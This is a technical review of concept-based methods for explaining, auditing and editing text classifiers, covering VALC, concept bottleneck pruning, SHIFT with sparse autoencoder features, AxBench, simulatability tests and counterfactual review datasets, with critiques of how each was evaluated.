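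4. Run the classification head on each edited embedding, and keep the one with the lowest loss on the text's label. (The loss is low when the head gives that label a high probability.)

In a simple example, two concepts have means (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a text has the embedding (0.9, 0.3). If the first share is x, the second is 1 − x, and the squared distance to minimise is (x − 0.9)² + (0.7 − x)². The minimum is halfway between 0.7 and 0.9, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The embedding minus the mix (0.8, 0.2) is (0.1, 0.1), and the edit does not change this remainder.

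Suppose the classifier has weights (1, −1) and answers "positive" when the score is above zero:

| Edit | Embedding | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.6 | positive |
| Remove concept 1, ω = 1 | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.2 | negative |
| Remove concept 2, ω = 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | positive |
| Remove concept 1, ω = 0.5 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.2 | positive |
| Remove concept 1, ω = 2 | (−0.7, 0.3) | −1.0 | negative |

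Removing the first concept changes the answer once ω exceeds 0.75. With ω = 2, the edit subtracts twice as much of the concept as the text contained, so it does more than remove the concept.

The choice in step 4 depends on the supplied label. For the same text and classifier, the algorithm removes concept 1 if the label is negative and concept 2 if it is positive.

The edit uses only the means from VALC, not the covariances, the concept mix θ or the word probabilities φ, so the cluster centres from K-means would work in the same procedure. VALC learned the means from word embeddings, but the accuracy experiments edit the CLS embedding. A mix of word concepts may fit the CLS embedding badly, and the paper does not report how well it fits.

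### Accuracy before and after

Wang and colleagues tested the edit with 100 concepts on the BERT classifiers whose heads alone they had trained. The table gives the accuracy on the test texts in percent:

| | 20 Newsgroups | M10 | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 51.26 | 69.74 | 93.72 |
| SHAP and LIME | 61.74 | 75.60 | 95.96 |
| BERTopic | 60.76 | 76.79 | 95.52 |
| CETopic | 61.93 | 79.18 | 96.86 |
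| VALC | 62.54 | 80.74 | 96.41 |
| BERT fully fine-tuned, no editing | 64.38 | 82.54 | 97.76 |

VALC gains about 11 percentage points on the newsgroup posts and the scientific texts, which brings it close to a fully fine-tuned BERT. CETopic does better on BBC News, but the test set there has only about 223 articles, a tenth of the collection, so CETopic's lead amounts to one article and VALC's entire gain amounts to six. The researchers ran each experiment once because the editing is deterministic. But training the classifier and the concepts involves randomness, so a single run can't show how much the results would vary.

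The edits also differed between methods. For BERTopic and CETopic, the researchers deleted the words belonging to a concept from the input. For SHAP and LIME, they treated each of the 768 coordinates of the CLS embedding as a concept and replaced one coordinate with its average over the batch. Any difference in accuracy could therefore come from the type of edit rather than the concepts.

The strength factor ω matters a great deal:

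| | 20 Newsgroups | M10 | BBC News |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 51.26 | 69.74 | 93.72 |
| Random concept, tiny step | 51.13 | 69.76 | 93.72 |
| VALC, ω = 1 | 54.63 | 73.56 | 95.52 |
| VALC, "optimal" ω | 62.54 | 80.74 | 96.41 |

With ω = 1, the edit removes exactly as much of the concept as the text contains, which is the natural meaning of removing a concept. At this setting, VALC comes last on two datasets and ties for last on the third. About two-thirds of its gain on 20 Newsgroups and M10 comes from adjusting ω, an option the other methods did not have. The researchers don't say how they found the best value. If they picked it by accuracy on the test set, that alone would inflate the results.

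### Choosing the edit by the right answer

Step 4 has a more serious problem. The printed algorithm takes "labels y" as an input and, for each text, chooses the concept whose removal most lowers the loss on that text's label. The reported accuracy is for the test set. If y contains the true labels, the procedure chooses each edit using the same answers that its accuracy is then measured against.

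The paper does not say that these are the true labels, and it only promises to release the code that would settle the question. But the results make it unlikely that y contains the classifier's own predictions, because the algorithm would then choose edits that strengthen those predictions, including the wrong ones, and accuracy would hardly change. The researchers could also have chosen concepts on training texts and used the same ones for the test texts, but the printed algorithm contains no such step.

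With the true label available, meaningless edits can raise accuracy too. Suppose a classifier is right 70% of the time, and each of 100 arbitrary edits has a 2% chance of correcting any given mistake, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them works is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.87

Accuracy could then rise to 70% + 0.87 × 30%, or 96%, provided that the algorithm leaves correct predictions alone.

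Real edits are not independent, and many shares may be zero, so VALC has fewer than 100 separate chances to correct a mistake. It corrected a net 23% of the mistakes on 20 Newsgroups, 36% on M10 and 43% on BBC News. But if each edit had an independent 2% chance of correcting a mistake, 13, 22 and 28 edits would be enough to produce these figures.

The 2% may be too low. With two labels and a linear classifier, subtracting a random vector moves the score towards the true label half the time, and if ω is large enough, every such vector corrects the mistake. Subtracting random vectors without using the true label would break as many predictions as it fixed, but an algorithm that is given the label can pick the vectors that help. This could be why a well-chosen ω makes so much difference.

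The SHAP and LIME results suggest that edits can raise accuracy without using concepts. Both methods normally assign importance scores, but the scores don't affect the edit here, so their accuracies are identical. The edit only requires choosing one of 768 coordinates, none of which anyone has interpreted. If the researchers chose the coordinate by its effect on the true label, as the comparison seems to require, they tested arbitrary edits with the label available. These edits raised accuracy by 10.48 points on 20 Newsgroups, 93% of VALC's gain. On M10 they achieved 53% of VALC's gain, so the concepts, or the adjusted ω, may have added something there.

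It is also odd that the paper calls the fully fine-tuned BERT an "Oracle", since fine-tuning uses only the labels of training texts, as any classifier does. If step 4 uses the true test labels, the edited classifiers have information that BERT lacks, and nobody could obtain their accuracy on new texts, whose labels are unknown.

The paper's random control does not address any of this. It picks one concept without using the label and subtracts only a hundredth of its mean, compared with 0.8 of a mean in the worked example, so it predictably changes almost nothing. A fair control would replace the 100 concept means with 100 random vectors of the same lengths and let the algorithm choose among them using the same labels. The random vectors should vary in the same directions as real embeddings, and ω should be tuned on validation texts separately for each set of vectors. Only the gain beyond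 this control could count as evidence for the concepts.

Label-based editing can still help diagnose known mistakes. For the petroleum chemistry text that BERT assigned to agriculture, one could subtract the farming concept and see whether the label changes, then do the same with unrelated concepts. If half of those subtractions also change the label, the farming concept is a poor explanation of the mistake.

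### Pruning a concept for a whole class

Yuksekgonul and colleagues change how a classifier uses a concept for an entire class, so they don't have to choose a separate edit for each input. Their experiments are on images. For example, a classifier might be trained on pictures of tables that all contain a dog, then have to recognise tables without dogs. The edit is meant to stop the classifier from treating dogs as evidence of a table.

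The method first converts the trained network into a post-hoc concept bottleneck model. For each concept in a list, it fits a CAV to example pictures, as in TCAV. It then measures how far a picture's embedding extends along each CAV and trains a simple linear classifier on these measurements alone. Each concept therefore has a visible weight for each class, and pruning means setting one of these weights to zero.

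For example, suppose the weights for "table" are 3 for dog, 1 for wood and 1 for legs. Pruning sets the dog weight to 0. The scores for "table" may now be too low relative to those for other classes, so the researchers also tried rescaling the remaining weights to 2.5 each, which restores the original total of 5.

They tested this in ten situations where a class appeared with a particular object in training but without it in the test. The table gives the average accuracy. The hybrid version adds a second classifier that uses the whole embedding to make up for anything missing from the list of concepts.

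| | Concept bottleneck | Hybrid version |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Pruning | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Pruning and rescaling | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the new kind of pictures | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Pruning with rescaling achieves almost half the gain of fine-tuning and needs no pictures from the new setting. Pruning alone achieves only about a seventh, so most of the benefit depends on the rescaling. The hybrid version gains less because its second classifier can still detect the dog in the embedding.

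That is an awkward trade-off, since the hybrid exists to recover the accuracy that the bottleneck loses. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the original network was 70.1% accurate, the bottleneck 52.0% and the hybrid 68.0%. The bottleneck is also a new classifier built on the original network's embeddings, so a successful edit shows that the new classifier relied on the concept but is weaker evidence that the original network did.

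In these ten cases the researchers knew which concept to prune, so they ran a second experiment in which 30 volunteers, mostly machine learning practitioners and researchers, chose what to prune. The volunteers saw the classification task and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, but no accuracy figures. Across nine situations, they pruned an average of 3.65 concepts per situation and took about half a minute on each.

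| | Concept bottleneck | Hybrid version |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Pruning by volunteers | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Greedy pruning with test labels | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the new kind of pictures | 82.4% | 85.6% |

All 30 volunteers raised the average accuracy. Randomly removing the same number of concepts from the same ten lowered it, so the volunteers' judgement mattered. This is a better control than VALC's because it matches the size of the edit.

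Greedy pruning repeatedly removes the concept whose removal most improves accuracy on the test pictures. It resembles VALC's step 4, but it makes one set of choices for the class instead of a new choice for each input, so it has far fewer opportunities to benefit from chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues still call it an oracle because it needs "leaked" knowledge of the test pictures, and they report it only as a reference point.

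The volunteer study gives accuracy only for the affected class. If an edit makes a classifier more likely to predict "keyboard", the classifier will recognise more keyboards, but it may also mislabel other objects as keyboards, and those errors would not show up in these figures.

Later work on text still uses lists of readable concepts. *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (2026) cites post-hoc bottlenecks as a way to edit a whole model. It also describes Text Bottleneck Models, which find concepts for a text-prediction task and measure them in each text. These examples don't show that pruning works as well for text as for pictures of tables.

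### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

The best evidence for text comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), which uses SAE features to remove a gender shortcut from a profession classifier. Its method is called Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT).

The texts come from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every training example correctly by recognising gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was linear and built on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters.

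SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's loss on the training texts.
2. Have a person inspect each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero for every text.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the original training set with those features still switched off.

Measuring each feature's effect exactly would require a separate run of the model with that feature at zero. Marks and colleagues estimate it from gradients instead. The simplest estimate is

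effect of switching off ≈ gradient of the loss × (0 − feature value)

If a feature has a value of 2 and the gradient of the loss is −0.3, switching the feature off should raise the loss by about 0.6, so the feature was helping the classifier. The gradient can change as the value falls from 2 to 0, so the researchers used a more accurate version that combines the gradients at ten points. They summed each feature's effects over the words of a text, then averaged these sums over texts.

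This procedure selected 67 features. For each feature, the researchers looked at the passages of general text that activated it most and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promoted language associated with women in biographies of women.

Step 3 uses the same arithmetic as VALC, because setting a feature to zero subtracts its value times its direction from the activation. Unlike in VALC, a person chooses the features once, without any test labels, and the same choice applies to every text.

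In the next table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. The ideal is 50%. Because the four groups are the same size, the last two columns can be calculated from the accuracy for profession, P, and the figure for gender, G. Accuracy is P + G − 50 on male professors and female nurses, and P − G + 50 on female professors and male nurses.

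| | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| 55 features chosen with test labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| 55 neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
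| Trained on all four groups | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

The unedited classifier misclassified three-quarters of the female professors and male nurses, which shows that it relied heavily on gender. SHIFT raised accuracy on these groups by 60 percentage points. It also lowered accuracy by nearly 7 points on the groups that the shortcut had helped, and retraining recovered part of that loss. Although gender still perfectly predicted profession in the retraining set, the classifier did not start relying on it again, presumably because the edit had removed most of the gender information.

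The researchers also used the labels of the balanced set to find the 55 neurons that seemed most responsible for the gender signal, and replaced each with its average value. This worked much worse than editing the features that people had chosen without labels. In the VALC experiments on 20 Newsgroups, editing single coordinates had worked almost as well as editing concepts, but those coordinates were chosen separately for each text. Here the same 55 neurons have to work for every text, which leaves much less room for correcting predictions by chance.

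Marks and colleagues also tried a classifier whose only input was a text's similarity to each concept vector in a list. It reached 83.3% for profession and 60.1% for gender. SHIFT did better on both.

The researchers state that a person can use SHIFT without knowing the unintended signal in advance, but they made the judgements themselves and knew that the signal was gender. A stronger test would use people who had not been told. The comparison also lacks a version that removes 55 of the 67 features at random. The result covers one small model and one pair of professions, with a shortcut that is unusually easy to recognise. Features for a hospital's writing style or the length of a text might be harder to judge.

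The SAEs also fail to reconstruct 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and a person cannot inspect the part they miss. Information about gender could remain there after every gender feature is turned off.

### Later versions of the test

Most later work uses SHIFT to compare SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, replaces the person's choice of features with an automatic one. It trains a probe for the unwanted signal, such as gender, and switches off the features that contribute most to the probe. It does this on Bias in Bios and Amazon reviews. In checks by people and language models, the chosen features matched the intended concepts well.

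*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same procedure and gives the formula for the score:

score = (accuracy after the edit − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

For the original SHIFT experiment, this score is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. All three accuracies must come from the same balanced texts. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), which still uses the score, explains it with an example in which the accuracy before editing is 95%, measured on biased texts, and the unbiased classifier's accuracy is 75%. These values make the denominator negative, so an edit that lowered accuracy would get a positive score.

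The automatic version takes less work and is easier to repeat, but it needs gender labels to train the probe. It therefore measures whether an SAE isolates a known signal. The main attraction of SHIFT is that a person might notice an unknown signal, and the automatic version can't test this.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) applied CircuitLasso, a new method for finding the relevant features, to the professions task. Its accuracy for profession was similar to SHIFT's and sometimes slightly higher, and its accuracy for gender stayed near 50%. This is reassuring about the general approach, but the same result for a shortcut that nobody had identified beforehand would be more informative.

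### Side effects to measure

Accuracy before and after an edit is a net figure. An edit that corrects 30 predictions and ruins 20 looks the same as one that corrects 10 and ruins none, though a user would probably prefer the latter. Anyone who edits a classifier should also check the following:

- How many correct predictions become wrong, separately for each label and each group of people. SHIFT's loss on male professors and female nurses is invisible in its overall accuracy.
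- Whether other concepts change too. If praise has the direction (1, 0) and awards the direction (0.6, 0.8), subtracting one unit of praise also removes 0.6 units of awards. Probes for related concepts, run before and after the edit, would reveal this.
- Whether the concept is really gone. A probe trained before the edit may fail only because the activations have moved, so the check needs a new probe trained on edited activations.
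- Whether the edited activation still resembles a normal one. A large ω can push it into a region where the classifier has never had to work. One sign of this is accuracy far below guessing, as in the CLVQ-VAE test on film reviews.
- Whether the classifier's confidence still matches its accuracy. Pruning a large weight lowers the scores of one class relative to the others, even for texts where the concept was legitimate evidence.
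- What a random edit of the same size does, with the same access to labels.

For a local edit, these checks require running the procedure on many texts, including ones the classifier already labels correctly. They also require choosing the concept without using the true label, for example by always removing the concept that a person has judged irrelevant. Otherwise the algorithm can use the label to avoid most of the damage, and the side effects will appear only when someone uses the edit on new texts.

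## Choosing between hand-defined and learned concepts

The choice between hand-defined and learned concepts depends mostly on whether there is already a suspicion to test. Researchers can use hand-defined concepts to test a suspicion they can already state, for example that an abuse detector reacts to the word "Muslims". Learned concepts can also reveal cues that few people would have suspected, such as the couches that Mu and Andreas found by searching a classifier's neurons.

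### When the concept is known in advance

For known concepts, a few labelled examples usually work better than a ready-made dictionary of learned features. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, language models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using two layers of each model and 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it, and the comparison texts were ordinary responses. The test set also included harder cases that used a related word in a different sense.

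Some methods learned a direction from 144 labelled examples per concept, while the SAEs were already trained and had an automatically written name for each feature. Wu and colleagues tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text and steer the model to include it in its answers. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

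| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE feature chosen by its automatic name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

The list of concepts came from the SAEs' own feature names, which should have favoured the SAEs. Choosing features using labelled examples instead of by name closed 90% of the detection gap between SAEs and the mean-difference method. The SAEs therefore usually had a suitable feature, but it was often not the one whose name matched the concept. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic names, which tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas.

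Counting words gives an AUC of 0.914 on the detection test, so vocabulary alone is enough to detect most of these concepts, despite the harder cases. The test is therefore weak evidence about which method best represents an idea that people can express in many different words.

The direction that best detects a concept can be a poor one for steering, as in the earlier example of praise and text length. The linear classifier was nearly the best detector but steered worse than the SAEs. A vector that detects a bias well may therefore be a bad choice for removing it.

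### When nobody knows which concept to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such tests leave out what SAEs are best at. Detection and steering start with a concept the researcher supplies, while discovery is a search for unknown concepts, such as the properties of a headline that predict how many readers click on it. They recommend SAEs for discovery. They accept that SAEs may be less effective for known concepts, but they don't rule out that use and cite some encouraging results.

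An SAE's reconstruction of an activation cannot contain more information than the activation itself, which helps explain why SAEs do poorly at detection. In 113 classification tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues studied, such as recognising the names of basketball players, classifiers trained on SAE features did not outperform classifiers trained directly on the activations, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong.

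For headlines, discovery works like this:

1. Train an SAE on vectors that represent the headlines.
2. Select the features that best predict the number of clicks.
3. Have a language model name each selected feature from the headlines that activate it.
4. Label headlines directly for the named concept, and test whether the concept predicts clicks.

The best reply to critics of learned features depends on the fourth step. A feature that misses a third of the headlines about protests is a poor protest detector, but it can still suggest "protests" as an idea to test. The researcher then tests the idea using the labels and no longer needs the feature, so most errors by the SAE or the naming model lead to a wasted test instead of a false conclusion. The labelled headlines should be ones that weren't used to find the feature, because a search through thousands of features will find some that predict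 clicks by chance.

There is decent evidence that this method works. In earlier work by Movva and colleagues, who support the method, it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word sequences or direct prompting of a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. It has also revealed some unwelcome patterns in data about which AI responses people prefer, such as toxic responses often winning and responses that emphasised environmental sustainability often losing.

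These studies explain patterns in datasets, and a concept that predicts clicks may not cause them. Similarly, a concept that predicts a classifier's label may not be one the classifier uses. But classifiers are easier to study than readers, because researchers can change a text and run the classifier again.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also defend SAEs on known concepts. They replaced the features' automatic names with tags that users had given to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens that activated it and checked how well this share predicted each tag. They kept the 50 best matches among features that also appeared to influence the model's output. With these features, SAEs steered Gemma-2-9B almost as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting.

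This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated SAE features, since LoRA's AxBench score is more than twice that of the mean difference. But the two sets of concepts are not comparable. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that their SAEs represented best, whereas a user with a particular concept in mind may not find a feature that matches it well. Their method also needs labelled texts, so it loses the main advantage of an SAE, which is learning without labels.

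### Removing concepts and rebuilding predictions

Given a list of concepts, one can test each by ablation, the kind of removal described earlier. One can also rebuild the activation from the concepts alone, pass it through the remaining layers, and measure how often the predicted label stays the same. This share, called the recovery accuracy, is more informative than the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the concepts, because the original network's later layers make the prediction.

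The result of an ablation depends on which texts go into the average. Suppose a concept is active in 2% of texts, and removing it changes the predicted label of half of them. Its effect is 50% on the texts where it is active, but 1% over the whole dataset. An audit should report both figures, because the first measures how much the classifier relies on the concept when it is present, and the second measures how many predictions depend on it overall.

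*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) uses both tests to compare five ways of extracting concepts. It introduces ClassifSAE, which trains an SAE on the classifier's own texts, together with a small second classifier that must reproduce the original predictions from a subset of the features. ClassifSAE also penalises features that are active in more than about 10% of texts. HI-Concept, an earlier method, instead rewards concepts for influencing the prediction.

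The experiments covered seven language models with 110 million to 8 billion parameters, and four datasets of news, film reviews and tweets. Each method extracted 20 concepts. These are averages over the seven models:

| Method | Recovery accuracy | Labels changed by removing an active concept | Sentence similarity | Texts in which a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
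| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| Ordinary SAE | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

Le Bail and colleagues measure interpretability by sentence similarity. A separate language model compares all the sentences that activate a concept, and a score of 0 means that they are no more alike than random pairs from the dataset. This measure favours concepts with narrow subjects. Sentences that praise a film, a restaurant and a goalkeeper have little else in common, so a good concept of praise could score well below a detector for the word "goalkeeper".

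ClassifSAE and HI-Concept each do best on what their training rewards. HI-Concept's concepts have the largest effect on predictions on average, but they are active in half of all texts, and those texts are not very similar. Some of these concepts may be little more than the label itself. The ranking of the two methods also depends on the model. On BERT, removing a concept changed 29.7% of labels for HI-Concept and 9.9% for ClassifSAE, but on Llama, the largest model, the figures were 7.3% and 17.6%.

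Useless concepts can still give high recovery accuracy. Independent component analysis reached 98.2%, although each of its concepts was active in every text and had almost no effect on its own. Four concepts that copied the scores of the four news labels could reach 100%. Removing them would also change many predictions, so a list of concepts can pass both tests and still be uninformative.

*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) uses a language model to rate how understandable the learned concepts are, and the ratings guide further training. This produces a new classifier that predicts from these concepts, so the method is more useful for building a classifier than for auditing one already in use.

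### Asking someone to simulate the classifier

A good explanation should help people predict what the classifier will do. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, turned this into a test with three phases:

1. The simulator, a person or a language model, reads a description of the task and possibly a list of concepts that matter for each label.
2. It sees example texts with the classifier's predictions, and possibly the concepts behind each one.
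3. It predicts the classifier's labels for new texts, without any explanations.

The score is the share of the classifier's predictions, including its mistakes, that the simulator gets right. Explanations in the third phase would reveal the answers.

Studies with people are expensive, so Poché and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, running 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. They described most concepts by the five words that activated them most. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each activation from a few positive parts, ranked first. SAEs and independent component analysis tied for second. Two older methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation. Non-negative matrix factorisation needs activations without negative values, so the researchers could apply it only to the two classifiers they had trained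 to produce them.

However, explanations made no clear difference when the simulator knew the real label names. A language model can read a biography and recognise a surgeon without knowing anything about the classifier. The experiments therefore also included versions with anonymous labels such as "Class_0", where explanations clearly helped.

A year later, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found problems with both versions. They used newer and mostly smaller simulators, and chose equal numbers of texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and incorrectly. A simulator that always gives the correct label would therefore score 0.5. With real label names, a simulator that saw only the task description scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches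 every correct prediction. It apparently did this without information about the classifier, perhaps because some texts mislead both models in the same way.

The quality of the concepts hardly affected the scores. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, an SAE concept that supported "dentist" included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while a concept from singular value decomposition included "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" and counted against "dentist". Both methods still scored 0.712 on average. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator had more trouble finding the answer on its own.

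For anonymous labels, ConSim added a deliberately empty explanation whose only concept was the name of the predicted label. For example, it linked "Class_0" to "surgeon". This explanation beat every real method because it revealed what the anonymous labels meant. The clear gains in ConSim may therefore come partly from concepts that gave away the label names, as any good list of words about surgery would.

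These findings come from simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models might use explanations better. People could take the same shortcuts, though. A useful simulation test needs texts on which the classifier behaves unexpectedly, the same simulator without explanations as a baseline, and the label-name explanation as a second baseline.

### Changing one aspect of a text

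The most direct check is to change the concept in the text and leave everything else alone. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) provides a dataset for this, built from short restaurant reviews. People rewrote each review to change one of four aspects: food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, "Great food, but the waiter ignored us" might become "Great food, and the waiter was lovely". Other people then rated the sentiment of each aspect and of the whole review.

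For a classifier f, a review x and its rewritten version x′, the effect of the change is

effect = f(x′) − f(x)

If the probability of "positive" rises from 0.40 to 0.85, the effect is 0.45. An explanation method that predicts an effect of 0.30 is wrong by 0.15. Averaging this error over many reviews gives each method a score, which puts concept vectors, ablations and other explanations on the same scale.

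Simply comparing reviews of good and bad service would give a misleading answer, because restaurants with good service often have good food too. Suppose a classifier's probability of "positive" is

0.1 + 0.6 × (food is good) + 0.2 × (service is good)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. If the food is good in 80% of the reviews with good service and 30% of those with bad service, the average probabilities differ by 0.2 + 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.5. Service itself contributes only 0.2. Rewritten reviews give the right answer because the food stays the same.

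Rewriting a review to describe better service can introduce other differences, such as making the review longer or more enthusiastic. Paraphrases that leave all four aspects unchanged would show how much rewriting alone affects the classifier. The test covers only aspects that someone chose to rewrite, so people must name a learned concept before they can test it this way.

When no rewritten texts are available, one can try to remove the concept from the model. *CausaLM*, by Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), trains a copy of BERT so that a second network cannot recover the concept from the copy's activations. The copy must also remain good at predicting other concepts that should be kept. The difference between the predictions of a classifier built on the original BERT and one built on the copy is an estimate of the concept's effect.

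That estimate depends on knowing which other concepts to protect. In the restaurant example, good food makes good service more likely, so the easiest way to hide service quality may include hiding food quality. The method would then attribute part of the food's effect to service. Retraining can also change the network in other ways, so a difference between the two classifiers may be unrelated to the concept.

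*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) uses rewritten texts to train a second network, the proxy, to imitate the classifier. The proxy learns to match the classifier's output on ordinary reviews. It also learns to predict the classifier's output on a rewritten review from only the original and an instruction to change one aspect. In one version, the instruction is part of the input. In another, the proxy replaces part of its activation with the same part from a review that has the desired aspect, which trains it to store each aspect in a known place.

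After training, the proxy can estimate how better service would change the prediction for a new review without anyone rewriting the review. Training doesn't strictly require rewritten reviews either, because a different review with the same ratings for the other aspects can approximate one. But the proxy only has to match the classifier's outputs, so its internal concepts may differ from the classifier's. Its estimates are therefore strong evidence of how a change in service affects the prediction, but weak evidence of how the classifier computes it. The paper's best proxies predict about as well as the classifiers they imitate, so they can replace the originals.

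### A procedure for three common tasks

**Auditing for a known bias.** Suppose someone suspects that a film-review classifier gives lower scores to reviews that mention subtitles.

1. State the suspicion as a prediction about outputs: adding a neutral mention of subtitles lowers the positive score.
2. Write pairs of reviews that differ only in this mention. Write a second set with an equally long irrelevant addition, such as the film's running time.
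3. Run the classifier on all of them, and compare the average changes in score and the share of labels that change. With 400 pairs and 5% of labels changing, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points.
4. If there is an effect and it matters where in the network it arises, compute a mean-difference vector from the same pairs and test what happens when it is removed. The pairs already match in subject and style, so the vector is less likely to represent something irrelevant.

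Many audits can stop after the third step. If mentioning subtitles doesn't change the model's scores across a varied set of reviews, a high TCAV score is little reason for concern, because TCAV scores can be unstable. Concept vectors are more useful when the concept is hard to add or remove by rewriting, such as an author's first language.

**Searching for unknown shortcuts.** Here the learned concepts supply the suspicions.

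1. Collect texts from a different source as well as the original test set. A shortcut that always works on the original data causes no errors there.
2. Extract learned concepts from the classifier's activations on these texts. Also list the words most strongly associated with each label, since this is cheap and finds many of the same cues.
3. Rank the concepts by how much their removal changes the predictions, both overall and in the texts where they are active.
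4. Name the most influential ones, using weakly activating texts as well as the strongest examples.
5. Check each name with the tests for word cues, then treat it as a known bias and follow the audit procedure on new texts.

A search that tests 100 harmless concepts at the usual 5% threshold will flag about five of them by chance, so the threshold should be stricter. If the search finds nothing, the classifier may still have a shortcut that the extraction method failed to isolate. Running a second method with different settings reduces this risk somewhat.

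The simplest way to correct a classifier that can be retrained is to add the rewritten texts from the audit, with their correct labels, to the training data. In the image experiments of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, fine-tuning on suitable pictures clearly beat pruning concepts. Without such data, the best-supported option is SHIFT, followed by retraining on the original data. If the classifier is a prompted language model, it makes sense to change the prompt first. In AxBench, prompting steered models far better than any edit to the activations, but the task was to add a concept to an answer, which may be easier than ignoring a cue.

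Removing a concept completely is only appropriate if it is irrelevant to the label. Negative words are legitimate evidence of abuse, so an abuse detector that overreacts to "oppressed" should still be able to recognise them. It should instead be trained on examples of harmless sentences that contain such words. The labels used to evaluate a correction must not be used to choose it. The audit should then be repeated with new pairs to check that the bias has mostly disappeared.

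### Practice in late 2026

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to explain networks completely towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. One reason was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one tool for reading activations, in which one language model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from the description alone. This removes the separate step of naming a learned concept, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so they need independent checks too.
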